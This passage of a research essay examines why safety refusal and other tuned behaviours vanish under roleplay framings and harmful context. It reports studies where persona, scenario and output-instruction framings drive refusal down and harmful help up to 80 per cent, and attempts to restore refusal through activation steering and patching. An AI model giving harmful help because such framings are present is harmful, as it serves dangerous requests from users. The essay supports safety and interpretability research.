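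The source of the reckless advice mattered for Grok 4.1. When the advice appeared as the assistant's own earlier replies, the instruction to continue raised the model's misalignment from zero to 35 per cent for finance and 19 per cent for sports. When it appeared as the output of a software tool, misalignment stayed below 2 per cent. Gemini followed the pattern of reckless advice in both cases. In a smaller test, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers even when the harmful material was presented as examples to imitate.

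### Eight versions of a roleplay prompt

Chowdhury and colleagues applied this design to refusal and combined it with interventions inside the models. They wrote four roleplay framings and divided each into a persona, a scenario surrounding the request, and output instructions. Including or omitting each part gives eight combinations per framing. They kept the request, the chat template, and the wording and order of the remaining parts the same throughout.

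They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B on 457 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart for each by hand. The table gives the first three models' average results on the harmful requests. "Other" covers replies that neither refused nor gave substantial harmful help.

| Parts included | Refused | Harmful help | Other |
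|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% | 8.1% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% | 9.0% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% | 16.7% |
| Output instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% | 9.0% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% | 25.8% |
| Persona and output instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% | 8.8% |
| Scenario and output instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% | 10.5% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% | 15.4% |

Testing an addition only on its own can be misleading. The persona lowered refusal by less than 5 points on its own, but by 40 points when added to the scenario. Refusal and harmful help also need separate counts, because two of the combinations in the table had almost the same refusal rate, but one produced harmful help 15 points more often than the other.

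Across all four models, the interaction between the scenario and the output instructions was +35.0 percentage points of harmful help without the persona and −9.2 points with it. The parts therefore seem to reinforce each other without the persona and overlap with it. Some of this reversal may come from the percentage scale. Adding up the percentage-point changes in refusal from the table predicts a rate of −9 per cent for the full framing. Since a rate can't fall below zero, the parts are bound to look as though they overlap. Adding up the changes in log-odds instead predicts 7 per cent. The actual rate was 4.4 per cent, which suggests slight reinforcement. Without the persona, the log-odds calculation predicts 48 per cent refusal for the scenario and output instructions together, but the actual rate was 23.7 per cent, so the reinforcement there is more than an effect of scale. These calculations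 use averages over models and framings, which could hide different patterns in individual cases.

The language model that labelled the replies marked 9,302 of its 58,496 judgements as uncertain. If those labels were wrong in the least favourable way, either interaction could have the opposite sign. The large increases from adding the scenario to the output instructions, or the output instructions to the scenario, would remain.

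### Where the difference between harmful and harmless requests shrinks

For their internal measurements, Chowdhury and colleagues compared plain requests with complete framings on a larger set of 920 harmful requests. Depending on the model and collection, refusal rates were 41 to 99 per cent for the plain requests and 0 to 10 per cent with the framing. They then divided the requests that each model had refused when plain by whether the framing removed the refusal.

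In each group they measured how well the model's activations still separated harmful requests from their harmless counterparts. Let *r* be the average activation for the plain harmful requests minus the average for the plain harmless ones, and let δ be the same difference when the framing is present. The score is

ρ = (δ · *r*) / |*r*|².

A score of 1 means the framing left the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means nothing remained along that direction. If *r* has length 4 and δ extends 3 units along it, the score is 0.75. The researchers calculated the score at the tokens of the request and at the template tokens that open the reply. The ranges below cover the later layers of Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 refused nothing under any framing, so it has no group in which refusal held.

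| Position and outcome | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Request, refusal lost | 0.75–0.80 | 0.79–0.85 |
| Start of reply, refusal lost | 0.09–0.14 | 0.17–0.25 |
| Start of reply, refusal held | 0.26–0.30 | 0.35–0.40 |

The models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones while reading them, but most of that difference had disappeared by the time they began to answer. This agrees with the earlier finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and in roleplay prompts that other models generated.

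The framing might have reduced the difference between the two averages either by making harmful requests resemble harmless ones or by making harmless ones look suspicious. The first explanation is more likely, because the three models refused at most 2.2 per cent of the harmless requests under any framing.

Later text cannot affect earlier activations, so the output instructions, which came after the request, could not have weakened the difference at the request. Only the persona and the part of the scenario before the request could have done so, which makes the high scores there less surprising. The comparison between lost and held refusals avoids this problem because both readings come from the start of the reply. But the two groups contain different requests, and those that the model kept refusing may have been more blatant. In both groups the difference was far below its usual strength,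 so a model can evidently still refuse with less than a third of that strength.

### Restoring refusal under roleplay

To test whether the lost difference mattered, Chowdhury and colleagues added *r* − δ to the activations at the start of the reply without changing the prompt. With the best settings, this restored refusal for all requests under some framings. They treat these figures as exploratory because they built the correction from the same requests and searched many settings for the strongest result. The correction also failed in some cases. In Qwen3, it raised refusal by at least 99 points under two framings but by only 0.2 points under another.

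They ran a stricter test on 258 AdvBench pairs that they had not used to choose the settings. They shifted the activations towards the average activations for prompts that lacked one part of the framing, as if to remove that part, and applied the same shift to the harmless counterparts. The table gives the percentage-point increase in refusals when the prompt contained the scenario and output instructions but no persona.

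| Model | Scenario undone, harmful requests | Scenario undone, harmless requests | Instructions undone, harmful requests | Instructions undone, harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.2 | 33.5 | 33.1 | 2.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.6 | 87.4 | 31.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 36.1 | 13.9 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.9 | 0.3 | 37.5 | 6.9 |

In Gemma, refusals increased more for harmless requests than for harmful ones, so the shift is better described as a general push to refuse than as a repair of the response to harm. The Llama results are averaged over edits at two places in the network. At the first, undoing the scenario raised refusal of harmful requests by 31 points and of harmless ones by less than 1. At the second, the increases were 87 and 66 points. The first edit restored fewer refusals, but it is better evidence that something specific to harm returned.

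The persona made the results less predictable. When it was present, undoing the scenario still raised refusal by 80 points in Gemma, but by only 19 in Llama and 0.2 in Qwen3.

### Copying activations in both directions

Steering shifts the activations for every request by the same amount. In Llama, Chowdhury and colleagues also used activation patching, copying activations in both directions between two versions of the same request, one with a part of the framing and one without it.

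Three attention heads accounted for much of the scenario's effect. Replacing their outputs with those from a prompt without the scenario cut harmful help by 56.2 points, while copying their outputs from the scenario prompt into the prompt without it raised harmful help by only 20.5 points. For the output instructions, the same swaps in a different group of three heads cut harmful help by 29.5 points and raised it by 1.2. Copying into randomly chosen heads did not reproduce the reductions, as long as the important heads were excluded.

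Copying these heads' outputs could restore refusal more than it removes it even if the heads contribute equally in both directions and their effects simply add. Suppose the log-odds of refusal are +3 without the scenario and −1 with it, and the heads account for 2 of the 4 units between them. Copying their scenario-free outputs moves the log-odds from −1 to +1, which raises the probability of refusal by 46 percentage points. The reverse copy moves the log-odds from +3 to +1, which lowers the probability by only 22 points. The changes in probability differ because −1 is nearer to zero than +3, and the same shift in log-odds changes the probability more near zero.

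Now suppose that a persona subtracts another 2 throughout. The first copy moves the total from −3 to −1, a rise of 22 points, and the reverse copy moves it from +1 to −1, a fall of 46, so the reverse copy now has the larger effect. The researchers found a similar switch in the other components they tested with the persona present. Undoing the output instructions in one component then cut harmful help by 11.2 points, while the reverse copy raised it by 28.7. They scored only the text of the most probable reply, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the asymmetry would remain in log-odds.

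Further tests did not establish what the heads do. The researchers copied the heads' outputs between prompts to carry out an activity and prompts to analyse one. This changed harmful help by 44 to 59 points, but copying between two wordings of the analysis prompt also changed it, by as much as 25 points. The heads evidently respond to wording as well as to the kind of task. The researchers also looked for a chain from one influential component to another, but found nothing beyond what matched controls produced. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore claim that these components influence refusal, but not that they have found the pathway.

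### How far the roleplay results can be trusted

In the larger comparison, the plain prompts for Llama and the two Qwen models included a short system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, so the system message changed along with the framing. Gemma's template does not accept system messages, so Gemma received none in either condition. Its refusals still fell steeply, and its scores on AdvBench were 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply. The study of eight combinations also kept the system message constant and found a large loss of refusal. The missing message therefore cannot explain the main effect, although it may have altered the internal scores in the other three models.

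Of the 258 reserved pairs, 230 had already appeared in the project's earlier analyses, which could have influenced where the researchers looked. The detailed work on attention heads covers one model and one framing. In that setting, 57 per cent of the replies to harmless requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant before any intervention. So although copying the activations added almost no refusals of harmless requests, this is weak evidence that it leaves useful answers intact.

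The pattern counts against a simple version of the outweighed view, in which refusal is as active as usual but compliance scores higher. In that case, the difference between harmful and harmless requests should have stayed strong at the start of the reply. It was much weaker there, which suggests that the framing either suppressed refusal or removed something that normally triggers it. Outweighing may still contribute, since the framing could also have strengthened compliance, and nobody measured the log-odds of the two openings.

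Copying activations cannot distinguish suppression from a missing trigger. Replacing the three heads' outputs with those from the scenario-free prompt may have removed a signal that inhibited refusal, or restored one that refusal needs. Replacing them instead with their average over unrelated prompts would help tell these apart. Refusal should return if the heads had been inhibiting it, but not if they had stopped supplying a necessary cue.

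### Neutral text, graded amounts and a restored cue

The eight combinations also differ in length, because omitting a part shortens the prompt. Length alone can change how often a model refuses. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful tasks for AI agents. GPT-4.1-nano's refusals rose from about 5 to about 40 per cent, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80 to about 40 per cent or less. Both models also became much worse at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some refusals had little to do with safety training. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), a Claude Haiku model's refusals to answer questions with false premises rose from 0 to 90 per cent as the context grew from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. A roleplay framing is far shorter than the text added in these studies, but replacing each omitted part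 with neutral text of the same length would rule out length as an explanation.

Testing several wordings of each part would also help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that a preface claiming legal authority made small models refuse more often. Paraphrases matched in length and style also increased refusals, but not always by the same amount. In the model Apertus, changing only the wording of the lawyer's preface raised refusals from 34 to 57 out of 200.

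Researchers can also vary the amount of context to see whether the log-odds change steadily or drop at some point. The formula for growing numbers of examples predicts that the behaviour they show will rise steadily. Liu and colleagues found that it fell beyond a certain length. With reckless financial examples, misaligned answers dropped from about 40 per cent at eight examples to 8 per cent at 64, as refusals became more common. They used only one set of examples for this test, so its contents could be responsible. Still, it would be unsafe to assume that more of the same context always shifts behaviour in the same direction. *First Token Matters* instead varies the cue for the trained-in behaviour, using safety reminders of eight lengths, from a single word to a short sentence, at the start of a reply.

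The most direct way to test whether a context fails to trigger refusal because it lacks a cue is to restore the cue. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Any-Depth Alignment*, using replies that already contained harmful text. Models usually continue such replies. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, refused less than a quarter of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text. When the researchers inserted the tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of the reply, the same model refused more than 95 per cent of the time, even after 500 tokens. They did not change its weights or add any words of refusal. Maczan did the converse, removing the template from an otherwise unchanged question.

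However, the tokens may do more than supply a cue, because they also interrupt the harmful text and weaken its influence on what comes next. Refusal might therefore return even if it had been active but outweighed. A control would interrupt the reply in some other way. Zhang and colleagues compared the tokens with an ordinary line break and found that a classifier could detect harm much better from activations at the assistant tokens. That comparison doesn't show how often the model refuses after a line break.

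In Liu and colleagues' study, a system message that labelled the harmful material as untrusted evidence cut misalignment from 40–56 per cent to zero. The message both told the model how to regard the material and outranked the user's instruction to continue, so the experiment cannot show which of these caused the drop.

The roleplay prompts already contained the tokens that open an assistant's turn, so any missing cue must be something else, perhaps a sign that a real person will read and use the answer. Researchers could test this by adding a sentence saying that a real person will use the answer to both the plain request and the full roleplay framing, with a neutral sentence of the same length as a control. If roleplay works by removing this cue, the added sentence should raise the log-odds of refusal considerably under the framing but very little in the plain request, where the model already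 has the cue. A similar rise in both would mean that the sentence favours refusal regardless of the framing.

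## Whether these tests can separate the explanations

In a large chat model, researchers don't know beforehand which mechanism made courtesy or refusal disappear, so they can't check whether a test identified the right one. Small models trained on artificial data allow better checks, because the researchers wrote the rules behind the data and know what the models could learn from it. Most of this work is about how fine-tuning affects abilities the models learned earlier.

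### Old abilities beneath a thin layer

In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count letters in a string. In one experiment, they first trained a model almost entirely on counting the letter *a*, then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could get every answer right by counting *a* and adding one.

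The model seems to have learned this shortcut. It stopped reporting the number of *a*s, but a simple probe could still read that number from its activations. When the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the old answers came back and the new ones got worse. They call what fine-tuning added a wrapper, meaning a small change on top of an otherwise intact ability. Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate did more damage to the old ability.

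Retraining also revived the old task, though the advantage was sometimes modest. When early training had mostly left out *b*, revival took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had first learned to count *b*. When early training had covered both letters well, revival took between 100 and 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on language models that write children's stories, fine-tuning them to avoid plot twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 per cent. After 30 steps of retraining, the share rose to 56 per cent. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12 per cent, but reached 31 per cent. These percentages are noisy. Under another method, the share rose from 31 to 88 per cent, fell to 50, then rose to 75.

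In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach to safety. Each artificial input combined a task with some material, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design a bicycle" is harmless but "design a bomb" is not. Fine-tuning taught the model to answer unsafe combinations with an empty token, which stood for a refusal.

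The researchers had the weights from before and after safety training, so they could subtract one set from the other:

Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before).

If *a* is the activation that reaches these weights, the size of Δ*W*·*a* measures how strongly an input engages what safety training added. It was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones. Successful attacks scored about as low as safe inputs and had similar activations, as one would expect if the attacks never triggered refusal.

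The match is incomplete because *a* already includes the effects of earlier layers, which might have suppressed a signal of danger. The researchers also found that exaggerating Δ*W* made the weakest form of safety training more resistant to attacks. This should have made no difference if the attacks had not engaged Δ*W* at all, so the attacks probably left some of the drive in place.

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's work on conjugate prompting similarly supports the view that fine-tuning is unlikely to alter a model's underlying capabilities. Later researchers cite it as evidence that a different prompt can bring out an ability that fine-tuning seemed to have removed.

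### Two timescales of forgetting

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how long an old ability survives. The researchers trained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each rule replaces one symbol with a pair of symbols. Four rounds of replacement turn a single symbol into a sequence of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable rules. The researchers deleted three of the six and continued training on sequences that used only the other three. The deleted rules no longer occurred in the training data, but nothing in the training penalised them.

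They tracked how often the model used deleted rules in its own sequences and whether it could still interpret those rules. To test interpretation, they took a sequence written with kept rules and rewrote one part using a deleted rule for the same symbol. If the model still processed the two versions as synonyms, its internal state should barely change.

The share of deleted rules in the model's output soon fell from half to nearly zero, but its internal states stayed almost the same for orders of magnitude longer. During that period, the model could read a context written with deleted rules and predict an allowed continuation almost as well as the best possible predictor. It lost this ability much later.

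The learning rate, η, helps explain the difference. The training method changes each weight by roughly η per step, whatever the size of the error. If successive changes all go the same way, a weight moves a distance of about η*t* in *t* steps. If their directions are random, they partly cancel and the distance is about η√*t*. The number of steps needed to move a distance *D* is therefore

*t* = *D*/η for a consistent push, and *t* = (*D*/η)² for random drift.

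Tripling the learning rate should make a consistent change happen three times sooner and a random one nine times sooner. Luo and colleagues tested learning rates that spanned a factor of ten. The time it took for deleted rules to disappear from the output scaled as expected for a consistent change, while the time it took to lose understanding scaled as expected for a random one. Training had pushed directly against producing the deleted rules, but understanding decayed through accumulated noise.

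Two further experiments support this. When the researchers stopped training from lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely, understanding declined as quickly as before. When they pulled the weights back towards their original values strongly enough, the model kept its understanding, but the deleted rules did not return to its output.

Rules at higher levels of the grammar took longer to disappear from the output. The time grew as *k*^(ℓ/2), where *k* is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three rules kept, the fourth level should take about five times as long as the first. A simple theory in which fine-tuning only changes how the output step uses fixed features accounts for the first level. A version of the network restricted to small linear changes adapted too slowly at higher levels, so even the fast change involves more than reweighting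 fixed features at the output.

The same separation appeared in a model with 34 million parameters, trained on passages whose sentences switched at random between English and French. After further training on English alone, the model nearly stopped producing French well before step 100, but its representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. Models retrained from step 100 recovered French almost immediately, while those retrained from step 1,000 or later took much longer. Fine-tuning on French alone gave similar results, as did a version with English and Turkish. But the gap was far smaller than in the artificial grammar, and it appeared only in some cases in code models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

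The grammar experiments also show why relearning speed is an imperfect test of what a model has kept. Relearning slowed while the model's understanding was still intact, because further training kept making the deleted rules less likely. The lowest-level rules took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. Slow recovery may therefore mean that an ability has decayed, or only that its log-odds have fallen far.

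### When the context contains the old rules

A model that weighed the old grammar against the new one should change its output when a deleted rule appears in its input. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence from the old grammar and having it complete the rest.

Seven rules produced each first half, and each had an even chance of being a deleted one. The chance that none was deleted is (1/2)⁷, or 1 in 128, so more than 99 per cent of the contexts contained something impossible under the new grammar. A model that picked whichever grammar fit the context would therefore continue with the old one and use deleted rules about half the time. The tested model instead used kept rules almost everywhere. The main exception was the rule joining the two halves, which was a deleted one in a few per cent of sequences.

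This counts against describing the model as weighing the evidence for two grammars, as Bigelow and colleagues' formula weighs examples of a persona. But nothing had trained the model to make such a comparison. In the original data each rule was chosen independently, so an unusual rule in the first half gave no information about the second half. In ordinary text, by contrast, a rude opening makes a rude continuation more likely, and a language model learns this in pre-training.

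The bilingual model has the same limitation. Its training text switched languages at random, so a French sentence didn't make another French sentence more likely. After English-only training, the model quickly became worse at predicting French sentences, even when the preceding sentences were in French. A fairer test would use training data in which each sequence follows one of two sets of rules throughout, so that the opening shows which set applies. After fine-tuning on one set, an opening from the other should make the model follow the old rules again if it uses the opening as evidence of which set applies.

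### What carries over to a failing context

These experiments track a behaviour that the model had before tuning and that tuning removed from its output. In the quarrel over the apple tree, the model instead stops showing the courtesy that tuning added, though its weights don't change. We already know that courtesy is still in the weights, so showing that it persists there would not explain why it disappears from the output.

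A model can understand something well while almost never producing it, and this point does carry over. A feature that recognises polite text is therefore weak evidence that the model is still being pushed towards politeness. The two timescales may also explain where rival continuations come from. Luo and colleagues think that many tuned models are in the period between the fast and the slow change, when older ways of continuing a text no longer appear but still exist. A prompt that favours one of them does not have to teach the model anything new.

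The related superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pre-training and that later tuning mostly teaches it which formats to use with people. Raghavendra and colleagues, along with Lambert, objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving as tuning continues well past a small amount. They disagreed partly because words such as "knowledge" are vague.

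Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. For a task *T*, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define

*C*(*T*, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that reaches score δ on *T* when it can use θ.

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pre-trained model is available. For example, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3 32B's score on school mathematics problems to 72.2 per cent. None of the pre-trained models had scored above 30 per cent unaided. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so these lengths are upper limits on it.

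Vergara-Browne and colleagues also found that tuning makes good performance much easier to reach. The pre-trained Olmo3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score. After tuning, programs longer than about 10,000 bits improved the score little further. This may be partly because the tuning data included training problems from the same test.

If a program of a few hundred bytes can bring out an ability, it is less surprising that a short prompt can make a model stop being polite. But the program's length doesn't show how the change happens. A short prompt could supply a missing cue, strengthen a competing component or release an inhibited one. The study also didn't test politeness or refusal, only mathematics, translation and instruction following.

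### Whether suppression and outweighing are the same event

Suppression may just be how a network makes a continuation less likely. If so, "suppressed" and "outweighed" could describe the same event at different levels, and it would be a mistake to ask which is correct.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for this argument, using three levels borrowed from the neuroscientist David Marr: the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out that procedure. Bayesian formulas belong to the first level, while inhibition between features belongs to the lower levels. The formulas can be useful even when a model only roughly follows them.

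Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17 per cent when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined other models as they counted characters and found that intermediate layers represented the right answer, but a few late components reduced its probability. In Qwen2.5-3B, three groups of components in the last two layers lowered that probability by about 4, 9 and 8 percentage points. The preference for likely answers and the late reduction could be two descriptions of the same failure, though the models and tasks were different.

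Tuning can have a similar effect. In *The Wrong Kind of Right*, Deng, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on questions whose context supported a conclusion that resembled a stereotype. In 4.7 to 18.9 per cent of cases, the models rejected the supported answer but got a matching question right. In open models, late layers lowered the score of the supported answer, and comparisons with base models suggest that this began with instruction training. Deng and colleagues call this change inside the network suppression, but it is also a shift in likelihood produced by tuning.

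The argument for treating outweighing and full suppression as separate events is that they predict different experimental results. Removing the courtesy component makes courtesy even less likely if the component was outweighed, but changes nothing if it was fully suppressed. A component can't be both active and inactive at the same point in the same run. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They say explanations can coexist if they have different aims or simplify the network differently, but conflict if they have the same aim and level of abstraction yet describe different internal computations.

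Much of the dispute comes from using "suppression" for two processes. In the first, components near the output lower an answer's score, as the counting and stereotype studies found. This is closer to outweighing, as with the heads in the forbidden-word experiment. Lowering a courteous reply's logit by 5 changes the log-odds of courtesy over rudeness exactly as much as raising the rude reply's logit by 5. In the second process, inhibition keeps the courtesy component from becoming active. Removing the courtesy component can distinguish the two processes.

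Comparing the insult with a third possible reply, such as changing the subject, can sometimes show which logit changed. The log-odds of an insult over a change of subject stay the same if the quarrel only lowers the courteous reply's logit, but rise by 5 if it only raises the insult's logit by 5.

Passing a causal test does not prove that an explanation is the only one. Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to tell whether exactly one of two inputs was true. They could check every candidate explanation, and found several incompatible ones that passed the standard tests perfectly. Using several kinds of intervention narrows the possibilities, but there are far more to rule out in a large model.

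### A case with both inhibition and a strong rival

In the simplest arithmetic of the quarrel, the log-odds of courtesy are

*L* = max(0, *d* − *i*) + *r*,

where *d* is the drive to the courtesy component, *i* is the inhibition on it and *r* is everything else. In an ordinary conversation, *d* = 4, *i* = 0 and *r* = −1, so *L* = +3. Suppose that in the quarrel the drive stays at 4, inhibition rises to 2 and the rest falls to −4. The total is −2.

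| Change made during the quarrel | Log-odds of courtesy | Chance of courtesy |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 12% |
| Remove the courtesy component | −4 | 2% |
| Release the inhibition | 0 | 50% |
| Return the rival to its ordinary strength | +1 | 73% |
| Release the inhibition and weaken the rival | +3 | 95% |

The idea of one event at two levels fits the first row, since the quarrel lowers the log-odds by 5 whatever the mechanism. It doesn't predict the other rows without further information about the components. The two mechanisms together do predict them, with inhibition accounting for 2 of the 5 units and the rival for the other 3. A researcher who only released the inhibition might conclude that courtesy was suppressed, while one who only weakened the rival might conclude that courtesy was outweighed.

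Partial interventions can also mislead. Because the component cannot fall below zero, a small reduction in inhibition can have no effect even when inhibition is what silenced the component. If inhibition were 6 instead of 2, reducing it to 4.5 would change nothing, because it would still exceed the drive. Reducing it to 3 would raise the log-odds by only 1.

Something like this mixture may occur in ordinary use. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false statements. The models corrected 80 to 99 per cent of the statements when each appeared alone. The researchers then placed each statement inside a routine task, with an instruction that discouraged extra comments. The models now failed to correct between 19 and 90 per cent of the statements they had corrected before. The researchers allowed up to ten versions of each task, which may have raised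 these figures.

Chen and colleagues examined 134 such failures in Qwen3.5-9B and concluded that the model still detected the errors. Its activations at the false statement were nearly identical in the two settings, and its uncertainty about the words was highly correlated between them (0.96). But the words were the same in both settings, so a high correlation would be likely even if the model had not detected the errors. Matched true statements would be a useful control.

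The remaining evidence points to more than one cause. In early layers, the model's attention to the false statement was about 40 per cent lower when the statement was part of a task, which could weaken the tendency to correct it. The instruction to avoid comments also favoured a reply without a correction. In later layers, attention to the statement was more than twice the usual level, but the model was apparently already set to comply by then. Steering raised the correction rate from 0 to 58.2 per cent, so the model could still make corrections, but this result does not measure how much each cause contributed.

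### A sequence of tests

To separate the causes, researchers need several tests on the same failing context, together with a matched context where the behaviour appears.

The first test compares the tuned model with the model before that tuning. Let *M* be the tuned model's log-odds of courtesy minus the earlier model's. If *M* is the same in the quarrel as it usually is, this suggests that the tuning still has its effect but is outweighed. An *M* of zero suggests suppression or a missing trigger, and a value in between suggests a mixture. The comparison works best when the two models differ only in the training under study.

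Researchers can then find where the signal is lost by tracing it from the cue, through recognition of the situation, to the push for courteous wording, and looking for the earliest point where it differs between the two contexts. Swain and Dutta give a rule for individual features: if activity falls while inhibition stays about the same, the prompt has reduced the drive. One feature in Gemma-3-4B-IT lost 14 per cent of its activity under attack while the inhibition on it fell by about 10 per cent, so added inhibition can't explain the loss. When inhibition rises, researchers still have to check whether the drive fell too.

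Researchers then ablate the component in the failing context by replacing its activity with the value from a matched neutral prompt. They should hold dormant backup components at their original values. In the mixed example, ablation lowers the log-odds by 2 in the quarrel and by 4 in an ordinary conversation, so the component still makes half its usual contribution in the quarrel.

To test for inhibition, researchers reset all the inhibitors together to their levels in the context where the behaviour appeared. If inhibition was the cause, the component behind the behaviour should become active again before the behaviour returns. If the component stays inactive but the model becomes more polite anyway, the intervention has probably weakened the competing mechanism. Removing the inhibition of a single feature may not be enough to restore the behaviour, as Swain and Dutta found for refusal.

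Finally, researchers restore a cue they named in advance and compare its effect with that of neutral text of the same length. They can then repeat the test with the courtesy component ablated. If the cue still makes courtesy more likely, at least part of its effect comes through another route, such as weakening the insults' influence.

| Tuning's contribution, *M* | Effect of ablation | Effect of releasing inhibitors | Effect of restoring the cue | Likely explanation |
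|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | Large fall | None | None | Outweighed |
| None | None | Rise | None | Suppressed |
| None | None | None | Rise | Not triggered |
| Reduced | Smaller fall | Partial rise | None | Partly suppressed and outweighed |
| Reduced | Smaller fall | None | Partial rise | Weakly triggered and outweighed |
| None | None | Rise | Rise | Unclear |
| None | None | None | None | Unclear |
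| Usual | None | None | None | Unclear |

If releasing the inhibitors and restoring the cue both bring back courtesy, the component may be under constant inhibition that the cue normally lifts. The quarrel would then lack the cue rather than add inhibition. Courtesy would still be suppressed by definition, but the remedy would be the same as for a behaviour that nothing triggered. Researchers can check whether the inhibitors are just as active on unrelated text, such as a weather report. If they are, the insults did not cause the inhibition.

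If no intervention has an effect and *M* is zero, the researchers may have chosen the wrong cue, missed an inhibitor, or restored only one of several parts the behaviour needs. If *M* has its usual value but ablation has no effect, tuning must be acting through a component they have not found, or a backup must have taken over. Neither pattern is evidence for an explanation they did not test.

Researchers could first try the whole sequence of tests on models where they already know which explanation is correct. Jain and colleagues used software that builds a chosen program directly into a transformer's weights. With a similar tool, researchers could build one model that inhibits a behaviour, another in which a competing behaviour outweighs it, and a third in which the behaviour needs a cue that is missing. If the tests could not tell these models apart, there would be little reason to trust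 them on a chat model.
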